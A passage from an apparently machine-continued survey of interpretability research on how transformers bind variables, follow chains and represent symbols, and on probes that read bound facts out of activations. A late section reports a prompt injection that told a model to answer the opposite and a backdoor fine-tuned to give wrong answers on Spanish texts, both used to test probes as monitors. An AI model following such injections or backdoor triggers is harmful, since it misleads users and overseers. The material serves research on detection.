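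The researchers also tested the model on programs with 2 to 25 assignments, although it had always seen 16 in training. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The model did worst on the answers that had been easiest to learn, as we would expect if it still found them with a shortcut suited to programs of one length.

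Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its general method on top of earlier heuristics and overrides them when necessary. This differs from a common account of sudden improvements in training, in which a model discards its heuristics once it finds a general solution. The evidence for their conclusion is good for the line 1 heuristic, but the line 2 heuristic was active only early in training, so the model replaced that one. The experiments also don't show how the trained model determines that the value in line 1 is wrong and that it should use the one from the chain.

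### The missing signal in four-step chains

The account of how the value moves is least complete for the longest chains. In four-step programs, patching had an effect at the starting digit and at the next right-hand token, but the researchers then lost the signal. During training, the signals at the third and fourth right-hand tokens also appeared later and were weaker than those nearer the start. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of tracking longer chains. However, the model answered four-step questions almost perfectly, so the value must reach the end somehow.

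The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. If the value moved one step per layer, starting in layer 6, the model would run out of layers long before the thirteenth step.

A transformer can follow a chain in fewer layers by combining its links. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a letter, takes the letter that followed it, and repeats this *k* times. They proved that a transformer can do this with

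$$
\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2
$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 13 steps, that is five layers. Their trained models fitted the pattern, with four layers enough for 4 steps, five for 8 and six for 16. The attention patterns also resembled those in the proof, in which each layer can double the distance a pointer covers.

Wu and colleagues' patching experiments could not have detected this kind of processing, because the original and altered programs differ only in the starting digit. The links between variables are the same in both programs. If the early layers combine those links, the combined links are also the same, and copying activations from one program to the other does not change them.

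Suppose the short program ended with `w = z` and a question about `w`. If the model had already traced `w` to `q`, it could take the 8 directly from the "b" in `q = b`. The value would then skip the next two right-hand tokens, where the signal disappears, but it should reappear at the variable in the question, where Wu and colleagues found no such signal. Alternatively, the value might travel by several routes at once, so that changing one is not enough to change the answer. Patching several positions together would test this, as would changing a link in the chain instead of the digit.

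### The same lookup in sparse and very small models

Two other models trained from scratch find a variable's value in a similar way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, the researchers can often trace what individual parts do. When sparse and ordinary models performed equally well, the sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller.

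One of their tasks depends on a variable's type. The code sets a variable called `current` to either an empty set, `set()`, or an empty string, `""`. Later, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows the name, since the first is right for a set and the second for a string. The circuit works in two steps:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`.
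2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with the stored name and copies the type to the last token.

This arrangement is the same as in Wu and colleagues' model, where the value's token also holds the variable's name. Here the researchers could describe it at the level of individual channels, the single numbers that a head reads or writes. The circuit uses seven channels in two heads, with 100 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers are less sure of this circuit than of a simpler one that closes quotation marks, because the variable circuit's parts are not fully separate from the model's other functions. The task needs only one lookup, so it doesn't show how a sparse model would follow a chain.

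Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found the arrangement in a transformer with only two layers and one attention head per layer. The model reads assignments such as `c = 1, b = 17, a = 42` and then has to compute a sum such as `b + 19`, modulo 59. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its number, and copies the names in the sum to the last token. In the second layer, the last token attends to the numbers with matching names. An MLP then adds them.

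The MLP does the same calculation whether the sum contains variables or plain numbers. When Exoo and colleagues ran it with only the part of the attention layer that feeds it the numbers, it gave the correct total for 99.94% of pairs. The model also correctly answered 99.6% of questions in which a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training. It therefore appears to look up the value first and then use it, as a program would. Davies and colleagues found similar evidence in LLaMA-13B, where the same heads fetched values for several arithmetic operations.

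### Chains in pretrained models

Models trained on ordinary text are much worse at following a chain without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on people's birth years. When the text stated the year directly, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When a model had to find the year through another person, most did little better than guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%.

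Wu and colleagues' model is about 200 times smaller and follows four steps almost perfectly, so the architecture can't be what prevents the larger models from following two. Most of its training examples required the skill, which may seldom help in predicting ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* adds that larger models trained on more data may well do better.

There is some evidence that pretrained models also break a lookup into parts. *Latent Assembly* (2026) studied a Qwen model that reads a table of records, selects the first or last record, and returns one of its four fields. This gives eight cases. The researchers gave a search procedure the activations for all eight without labels and had it try all 840 ways of arranging them in a grid of two rows and four columns. For each arrangement, they fitted

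$$
z_{ij} \approx \mu + a_i + b_j,
$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation in row *i* and column *j*, μ is the average, and *a* and *b* are the contributions of the row and the column. The best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best. It also put all eight cases in the right place, with records as rows and fields as columns. The model thus represents the choice of record separately from the choice of field. As the paper acknowledges, this structure doesn't by itself show what the model uses each part for.

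A value can also be present in a pretrained model before the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave code models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the answer from the last token's activations. They also copied those activations into a prompt that contained the question without the program, and tested whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers before the second test did, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth.

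Part of this delay may come from the test, because removing the program also removes anything the later layers would still have read from it. But the comparison is useful for programs that do the same thing in different ways. When Chen and colleagues replaced a loop with the same steps written out one by one, the probe could read the answer at about the same layer. The two versions differed in the later stage, when the answer becomes usable, and a probe alone would have missed this.

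### What a variable is for

Real programs contain more than simple assignments, and a variable's role often depends on how it changes. Both `i += 1` and `total += price` add to a variable, but the first usually counts through a sequence and the second accumulates data. Researchers who study how people understand programs distinguish eleven such roles, including the stepper, which takes predictable values, the gatherer, which accumulates, and the most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value found so far.

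In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretrained models represent these roles. They wrote rules that label variables automatically and applied them to 126,926 files of real code in five programming languages. They trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, pairing each variable that had a role with a similar one that lacked it. The probes' average precision, a measure of how well they rank the true cases above the others, was 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones made little difference, so the probes weren't relying mainly on names such as `total`.

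The probes' accuracy depended heavily on where the researchers read the activations. They edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and checked whether a probe scored the original higher than the edited version. In the layer for which they report this comparison, probes at the variable's own name were right 50–59% of the time, close to guessing, while probes at the end of the statement were right 79–92% of the time. As with the right-hand tokens in Wu and colleagues' programs, the model can represent what a statement does to a variable only after reading the statement.

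These probes may still depend partly on familiar code patterns. Even at the best position, they classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role that the edit had removed. A simple classifier that saw only the characters of the code ranked the original above the edited version 75% of the time, compared with 81–88% for the probes.

The evidence that models use this information is weaker. Vasson and colleagues took directions associated with roles from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. When they removed such a direction while Gemma 3 12B wrote code, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Removing or adding these directions was not clearly better than using random ones at changing the role and producing a working program. The models contain information about what variables do, but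 these experiments don't establish how they use it or test whether they can work out a variable's value.

### Chains in long texts

The best-known test of chain-following in long texts is the variable-tracking task in RULER, a set of 13 tasks. An example in *ARM* (2026) has two chains. One assigns 12345 to X1, X1 to X2 and X2 to X3, and the other does the same with 54321 and three Y variables. The model has to list every variable whose value is 12345. Experimenters can add irrelevant text to make the prompt as long as they want.

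This task is easier than Wu and colleagues' because the model starts from the value and writes down the variables. After writing "X1", it can search for the line that uses X1, then do the same with X2. Each search needs only one step, so a high score doesn't show that a model can follow the whole chain internally.

Even so, some models fail. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) compares its attention design with grouped-query attention, a standard design in which several heads share keys and values. The table gives the variable-tracking scores for both designs.

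| Length of text in tokens | Virtual head attention | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 92.6 | 3.2 |
| 64,000 | 87.2 | 4.2 |
| 128,000 | 83.0 | 3.0 |

The model with grouped-query attention still averaged 73.0 on RULER, compared with 84.4 for the new design, so an average over 13 tasks can hide an almost complete failure at following chains. A very high average leaves less room for this. LLM Reference lists a score of 96.8 at 128,000 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, so the model must have scored at least 58 on variable tracking, even if it was perfect on every other task. The three groups of tasks in RULER's successor, *RULERv2*, cover retrieval and questions about documents but not variable tracking.

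For the strongest models, a closer equivalent is GraphWalks. According to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k*, the model must identify which nodes of a graph can be reached at a given depth, which requires following links from node to node. Agentpedia quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a 2026 model that Anthropic has since updated. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. When it only had to find a node's parents, which are one link away, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens. Following several links in a very long text still seems harder than following one, although questions with more links can also require longer lists of nodes.

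## What makes binding mechanisms arise in training

A transformer starts training with random weights and no binding mechanism. Wu and colleagues' model went through three phases before it could follow variables, and larger models in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs more consistently. Neither result shows whether the mechanism comes from the training data, the architecture or the size of the network. To separate these causes, researchers have mainly used a simpler task, in which a model continues an abstract pattern.

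### Patterns made of arbitrary words

In an ABA pattern, the third item repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern, it repeats the second. Psychologists have used such patterns, including in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, to argue that people process symbols. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "dog cup dog, pen sky pen, hat box", where the correct next word is "hat". The items are random tokens and no two examples share any, so a model can't rely on which words usually go together. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

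Yang and colleagues propose that the model answers in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third item of each complete pattern with the earlier two. They mark it as A if it matches the first and B if it matches the second.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the last token. They attend to the marked items and predict which variable comes next, in this case A.
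3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use that variable as a pointer and fetch the word it stands for, "hat".

The last stage requires the model to have bound A to "hat". Yang and colleagues assume it does this with something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs, but they do not test this assumption.

### Changing the variable without changing the answer

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues patched activations into the original text from two others.

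| Text | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: dog cup dog, pen sky pen, hat box | ABA | hat |
| Different rule: cup dog dog, sky pen pen, box hat | ABB | hat |
| Different order at the end: dog cup dog, pen sky pen, box hat | ABA | box |

The text with the different rule has the same answer as the original, so patching heads that carry the answer should have no effect. Patching heads that carry the variable should change A to B and move the model towards "box", the second item in the original's last pattern, although "box" is not the right answer to either text. The text with the different ending reverses these predictions, because the variable is still A but the answer is now "box".

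The score for each head is the change in the gap between the two logits:

$$
s = \left(f^{*}_{\text{box}} - f^{*}_{\text{hat}}\right) - \left(f_{\text{box}} - f_{\text{hat}}\right),
$$

where *f* is a logit before the patch and *f*\* is the same logit after it. If "box" trails "hat" by 6 before the patch and by 5.5 after it, the score is 0.5.

Patching from the text with the different rule had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the last token in middle layers. Patching from the text with the different ending had its effect at the last token in later layers. The account predicts these places and this order.

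Yang and colleagues had chosen the heads by their scores, so the heads' attention patterns provide a further check. The abstraction heads attended from the third item to the matching earlier one, and the retrieval heads attended to the word that should come next. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers brought it to zero only when almost no heads were left.

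Yang and colleagues then tested 12 more open models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers suggest that the mechanism may arise only with enough training data or a large enough model.

### The heads are ready before the examples

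*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) presents evidence that training builds the mechanism and that examples in the prompt then strengthen it. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on ABA patterns rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Largely the same heads were active throughout, and their effects grew up to eightfold.

Wessel then removed the examples, leaving only the two items to complete. Gemma followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. When Wessel copied in the outputs of 16 induction and retrieval heads from a prompt with ten examples, this rose to 56%. When the outputs came from a prompt with ABB patterns instead, the model tended to repeat the second item.

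Some of this effect could come from copying the answer, because the two prompts ended with the same items. But the retrieval heads, which carry the answer, raised accuracy only to 18% alone. Wessel also added a single vector for the rule, averaged over many prompts, and accuracy reached 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads, so the model still needed them to turn the rule into a word.

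### Varying the training data

Li and Webb trained models from scratch to find out what makes a network develop such heads. Most used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters. Each prompt had one complete pattern and the first two items of another.

These models learned only part of the mechanism that Yang and colleagues had found. Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but there were no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the last token held the two unfinished items in separate subspaces, and later layers rotated these subspaces so that the correct item ended up where the model reads its output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads emerge only when training includes a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies.

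Their main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the activations at the third item over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, which gave a vector for each rule. They then subtracted one vector from the activations in a new prompt and added the other:

$$
\mathbf{z} \leftarrow \mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}_A + \hat{\mathbf{e}}_B.
$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer the other rule requires. A high rate means the model represents the rule in much the same way regardless of the tokens.

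Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways, and greater diversity raised the flip rate each time.

| What they varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that only ever play one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
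| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for the number of training examples is the least informative, because models trained on few examples memorised them and failed on new ones.

If some tokens appear only as A in training and the rest only as B, a model can tell the rule from the third item without comparing it with the others. Models trained this way did almost perfectly on new prompts with the same roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but models with a much larger vocabulary did well even if every token had had a fixed role in training. A large vocabulary can therefore compensate for biased data, perhaps because learning a separate association for each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning the rule.

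The comparison of two rules with ten is confounded by pattern length, because the two rules are three-item patterns and the ten are five-item patterns such as ABCBA.

Li and Webb took these measurements when a model first reached 95% accuracy. With much more training, the flip rate also rose sharply in models with vocabularies of 50 and 100. Vocabulary size therefore seems to affect how soon the mechanism appears more than whether it appears. This may also explain why a model with 100 tokens, two rules and no fixed roles has a flip rate of 5% in one experiment and 98% in another that appears to use the same setting.

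The paper describes the solution these models learned first as statistical, which is questionable because every token in the vocabulary experiment was equally likely to play either role, so a token's identity carried no information about the rule. The model may instead have learned to recognise a repeated item separately for each token, which is feasible with a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

### Architecture and size

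Three features of a transformer look useful for processing symbols. It applies the same weights at every position, it separates the queries and keys that select information from the values it retrieves, and it compares items by multiplying vectors. Li and Webb removed each feature in turn, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they removed the shared weights or the separation, and averaged about 90% when they removed the multiplication.

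An MLP with no attention, which received the whole prompt as one long vector, also reached 100%, though it took about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Fixed roles reduced the MLP's flip rate in a similar way.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity makes symbolic mechanisms emerge and that the architecture isn't decisive. Their evidence is good for the property they measured, but with two rules, the flip rate tests for little more than a switch between "repeat the first" and "repeat the second" that works for any tokens. The MLP's perfect score could mean that symbolic processing needs no special architecture, or that a network can pass this test without anything like variables and pointers. Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the MLP does the task.

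Unexpectedly, a smaller model had a higher flip rate when it first mastered the task. With a vocabulary of 50, the rate was 96% for a two-layer model with half a million parameters and 0% for the standard model. The standard model mastered the task much sooner, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the solution the standard model learns first, so it has to learn the general one from the start. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a two-layer model can learn abstract patterns.

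These results make it unlikely that the original GPT-2 models were too small for symbol abstraction heads, since a network with the same design develops them when trained on the right task. GPT-2 probably lacked them because of how it was trained. Size may still matter in pretrained models, which have to learn symbol abstraction alongside everything else that helps to predict text.

### Binding IDs in networks trained from scratch

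Li and Webb tested whether diversity matters for binding too, using sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". The entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens, with new pairings in each sequence.

They then swapped the average vectors for the two binding IDs at the last token, which names the queried entity. In a question about Bob, the swap should change the answer from "tall" to "friendly".

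An MLP's answers, like the transformer's, flipped every time for entities not used to estimate the vectors. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, but at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary. The rate fell to 44% when every token could be only an entity or only an attribute during training, which is about the rate expected if the intervention left the model guessing between the two attributes.

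That last result makes it puzzling that binding IDs work well for names and countries in LLaMA, because ordinary text is full of fixed roles. "Alice" is nearly always someone who lives somewhere, and "France" is nearly always a place to live. The test may explain the difference. In the pattern task, Li and Webb measured the effect of fixed roles using prompts that reversed them. If they did the same here, the 44% shows how the model handles entities it has only seen as attributes, and it could still bind well when each token keeps its usual role.

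Li and Webb used patching to find where the transformer uses the IDs. They compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", which have the same answer but put Alice's pair in different positions. Two heads in the first layer carried information about the pair's position, and their outputs were similar for different entities in the same position. Heads in the third to seventh layers then retrieved the attribute. As in other tests with two pairs, it is hard to distinguish a binding ID from a record of whether a pair came first or second.

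### Whether to call these mechanisms symbolic

Yang and colleagues call the mechanisms "symbolic" because the mechanisms have two properties of symbol systems. A variable has the same representation whatever word it stands for, and it points to content stored at another position. On a classicist reading, the results vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because networks without built-in symbols learned to reason abstractly only by developing symbols. Yang and colleagues consider that reading reasonable, but add that their results count against the claim that symbol processing must be innate.

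The evidence doesn't support the word "only". Removing the heads shows that these models need them, but it doesn't show that every successful network would need them. By Li and Webb's own measure, models with small vocabularies solved new problems long before they showed any sign of symbols.

The main reply to the classicist reading is that the variables aren't fully abstract. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were more alike when the prompts used the same words. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model only approximates the three-stage procedure. They later found that a decoder trained on one set of words could tell ABA from ABB in prompts with entirely different words more than 98% of the time. Part of each output is therefore abstract, though this doesn't show that later heads use only that part.

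Wessel's experiments test this more directly. When the induction heads' outputs came from a prompt with the same rule but different words, they helped Llama 3.1 8B as much as outputs from a matching prompt. They had about 70% of the effect in Gemma 2 2B and only about half in Qwen3 4B. How much the variables depend on the specific words therefore varies by model.

People judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether they believe its content, and language models show the same content effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that approximate symbols might explain this effect in models, and perhaps in people. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose that symbolic systems describe the problems minds have to solve, while neural networks describe how minds approximately solve them. They also note that networks learn from language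 and code, which symbolic systems generate.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give symbols a larger part in the explanation. They fitted tensor products, a scheme co-author Smolensky proposed in 1990, to the activations of seven language models. They then edited single roles and fillers in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. For example, one edit made the model respond to "The spy helped the clever poet" as if the spy were the clever one. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90% of the time on average.

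McCoy and colleagues infer that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems, a position they call limitivism. The missing 10% is weak support for this, since it could equally mean that their description of the symbols is slightly wrong. Better evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It was right 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% with the tensor-product approximations, even though it was trained on the real ones. The approximations seem to be a cleaner version of a structure that is only approximate in the model.

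A classical program that can put any word in any role should also handle new combinations, but neural networks often fail to. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may build structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. Li and Webb's models with small vocabularies and fixed roles failed similarly when the roles were reversed.

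## Reading bound facts out of a model's activations

If a name and a country carry matching labels, a researcher should be able to read who lives where from a model's activations, without asking the model. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) develops probes that do this and output propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). Feng and colleagues hope that such probes can monitor a model whose answers may not reflect what it has read.

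### From words to statements

Earlier probes tested whole statements. Li, Nye and Andreas turned each possible state of a beaker into a sentence, encoded the sentences, and had a classifier choose the one that best matched that beaker. The number of possible statements grows quickly with the vocabulary, so Feng, Russell and Steinhardt looked for individual words first and then paired them.

Their texts draw on four domains: 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Each text describes two people and gives each of them a country, a food and an occupation, which makes six facts. The model is Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The method has three steps:

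1. **Find the words.** Each domain has its own probe, with one vector per word. The vector is the average layer 20 activation for that word, minus the average over the whole domain. At each token, the probe picks the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation, or no word if every product is below a threshold.
2. **Pair them.** For each country, food or occupation, the method picks the name with the highest binding similarity, a score computed in the binding subspace.
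3. **Name the relation.** A country always gives LivesIn, a food LikesToEat and an occupation WorksAs.

With 131 word vectors, the method can express 4,260 statements. But it doesn't decode the verb, so given "Carol fled Italy", it would presumably still return LivesIn(Carol, Italy) if the model bound Carol to Italy.

### Deriving the subspace from the model's behaviour

Feng and Steinhardt's averaging method gives the difference between two names' labels, $\Delta_E$, and the difference between two countries' labels, $\Delta_A$. These differences are enough to switch the labels, but they don't show how a name's label corresponds to a country's label. Researchers could fit a similarity measure to examples of bound and unbound words, but it would capture only the labels that occur in those examples.

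Feng, Russell and Steinhardt assume that there is a matrix *H* for which $b_E(k)^{\top}H\,b_A(k')$ is large only when the labels *k* and *k*′ match. To find it, they start with a text about two people and their countries. They erase the labels by moving both names' labels to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries, so the model can only answer at chance. They then add a vector **x** to the first name and subtract it from the second, and add a vector **y** to the first country and subtract it from the second. *F*(**x**, **y**) is the average probability of the correct country when they ask about each person.

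With no change, *F* is 1/2. Changing only the names should leave it at 1/2, because the countries still have identical labels, and the same holds for changing only the countries. For small changes, the first term that can matter is therefore the one that involves both:

$$
F(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \approx \tfrac12 + \mathbf{x}^{\top}H\,\mathbf{y}, \qquad H = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\nabla_{\mathbf{y}}F(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{0}).
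$$

This matrix of second derivatives is part of the Hessian of *F*, which gives the method its name. Suppose activations had only two components and *F* = 0.5 + 0.1*x*₁*y*₁. Then **x** = (1, 0) and **y** = (2, 0) would raise the probability to 0.7, while **y** = (−2, 0) would lower it to 0.3. Changes to the second components would not affect the probability. *H* would have 0.1 in its top left cell and zeros elsewhere, so the first component would be the binding subspace.

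In the real model, the researchers apply singular value decomposition, $H = USV^{\top}$, and keep the 50 strongest of 5,120 directions. The binding similarity of two tokens with layer 15 activations $\mathbf{z}_s$ and $\mathbf{z}_t$ is

$$
d(s,t) = \mathbf{z}_s^{\top}\,U S^{2} U^{\top}\,\mathbf{z}_t.
$$

The formula uses *U*, the directions found at the names, for both tokens. The researchers suspect that a name and its country have the same label around layer 15 and that the labels diverge in later layers.

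To check that the model uses these directions, the researchers took texts about three people and exchanged the 50-dimensional part of two names' activations. This made the model swap those two people's countries, whichever pair they chose, even though they had computed *H* from texts about two people. Exchanging random subspaces did not have this effect. Distributed alignment search, trained on two-person texts, found a subspace that worked for swapping the countries of the first and second people but not those of the second and third.

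The similarity score is less precise than these swaps suggest. It did not clearly separate the second person from the third, possibly because some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding. The main tests of the probes therefore cover only two people.

### Accuracy on stories and translations

The researchers built the probes from template texts, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They used some stories and translations to set the thresholds for detecting words, so these texts were not entirely new to the method.

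For comparison, they asked the model about each fact. The table gives the share of texts for which each method recovered exactly the right six facts, and the average overlap between the true and predicted sets. Overlap is the number of correctly predicted statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the two sets combined. If five of the six predicted statements are correct, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

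| Texts | All six facts: asking | All six facts: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The pairing step should be judged against a baseline overlap of 0.33, not zero. A method that finds every word but assigns all the attributes to one person would score 0.33, because it gets three facts right and three wrong. The probes scored close to this when the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one (0.29 to 0.33) or with the one from distributed alignment search (0.34 to 0.39 with 50 dimensions). The Hessian method therefore accounts for nearly all of the success in pairing.

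Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from finding the words. In the translations, the food probe found exactly the right foods only 58% of the time. If the four domain probes made mistakes independently, all four would be right for about 68% of the stories and 35% of the translations. Those figures are not far above the actual accuracy for complete sets of facts, which was 55% for the stories and 26% for the translations.

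Word order also affects what the probes recover. Some texts introduced two people together, then gave the second person's country before the first's. The probes recovered both facts in 44% of these texts, compared with 25% expected from random pairing and 0% from pairing strictly by order. The subspace therefore seems to encode both order and sentence meaning, which fits the evidence that binding labels record order. Requiring each person to have a different country raised the recovery rate to 76%.

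### When the answer departs from the text

The researchers then made the model's answers unreliable in three ways, including a simple prompt injection and a backdoor. For the prompt injection, they put an instruction before the text to give the opposite answer. For the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. They used the probes built for the original setting in both cases.

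| Condition | Texts | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer the opposite | Templates | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Instruction to answer the opposite | Stories | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Instruction to answer the opposite | Spanish translations | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Backdoor | Spanish translations | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The first test is more informative because the instruction came before the text and so, unlike one placed after it, could have changed the activations at the names and countries. The probes still worked almost as well as before. The backdoor did reduce the probes' overlap, from 0.78 to 0.68, so fine-tuning affected either the activations at those words or how well the probes could read them.

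The third test used texts that state the genders and occupations of two people. Both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate when the facts contradicted a stereotype, but the probes were less biased. The researchers infer that gender bias affects both how the model binds the words and how it answers afterwards, and a probe can avoid only the second effect.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt conclude that models may represent a text faithfully while answering unfaithfully. Their results support this for simple facts, and the results in Llama-2-13B-chat were mostly similar. The probes recover what the text states, whether or not it is true, so if a text falsely claims that Carol lives in Italy, the correct output is still LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The results don't show that the model believes the text or intends to deceive anyone, since a model told to answer the opposite needs some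 record of the right answer to avoid it.

For monitoring, a simpler alternative to probes is to have a second, uncompromised model read the text. When asked directly, the original Tulu scored 0.78 on the Spanish translations, better than the probes' 0.68 on the backdoored version. Probes have an advantage only if they reveal something specific to the model being monitored. In a related test, *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In standard evaluations, classifiers using the model's own activations did no better than those using another model's.

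### Beyond a fixed list of words and relations

Ideally, a monitor would report facts that nobody had thought to look for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that propositional probes are far from doing this, because they can't produce unanticipated propositions. But it describes the binding step as promising, because binding makes it possible to find concepts first and then combine them.

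The probes also cannot represent a relation between two items from the same domain, such as which of two people helped the other. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a learned linear map of the activations. After this mapping, the distance between two entities indicates whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other indicates how they are related. For example, "left of" and "above" would have different directions.

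Researchers trained a separate probe for each of five subjects, including family trees, spatial layouts and who follows or helps whom. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true structure was about 0.8 for whether a relation exists and 0.5 to 0.7 for its type. Moving activations along the learned directions also changed the probability of a correct answer. But the probes' accuracy fell as texts mentioned more entities. Adding two entities cut accuracy on the type of relation by more than half in two of the subjects. Accuracy also dropped substantially with new entity names.

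Facts that change may be even harder to read. In the models they probed, Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of every box's current contents, so a monitor may have no complete updated state to read before the model is asked a question.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The swaps in three-person texts show that the binding subspace affects answers in ordinary conditions. The researchers did not report similar swaps for the model under the injected instruction or with the backdoor, so the probes might recover a correct pairing that played no part in the wrong answer. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, gives an example of this risk: probes for ordering IDs found a clear geometric structure at one point in a model, but interventions showed that it had no causal role.

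*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) looked for correct bindings in cases where models simply made mistakes. The study gave 16 models the task from Ravulapalli and Chadha's capacity study, with eight bindings and some filler, and trained probes to read the duty at the last token of the question. In the 14 models with enough mistakes to measure, the probes found the correct duty in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight duties. When only the question changed, the probes' answers tended to change with it, so the probes were not just detecting which duties were in the list.

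The researchers then pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, and in Pythia-1.4B from 32% to 75%. Random changes of the same size corrected far fewer mistakes. The information the probe reads is therefore good enough to correct the model, but this doesn't show that the model had been using it, because pushing the activations towards the answer of any sufficiently accurate classifier could have the same effect.

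Disagreement between the probe and the model predicted mistakes better than the model's own confidence did, but not clearly better than the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty that requires no probe. The probes also did little better than guessing when a later instruction had overwritten a binding. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found a similar limit in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected corrupted context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer would be correct.

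### Monitoring for deception

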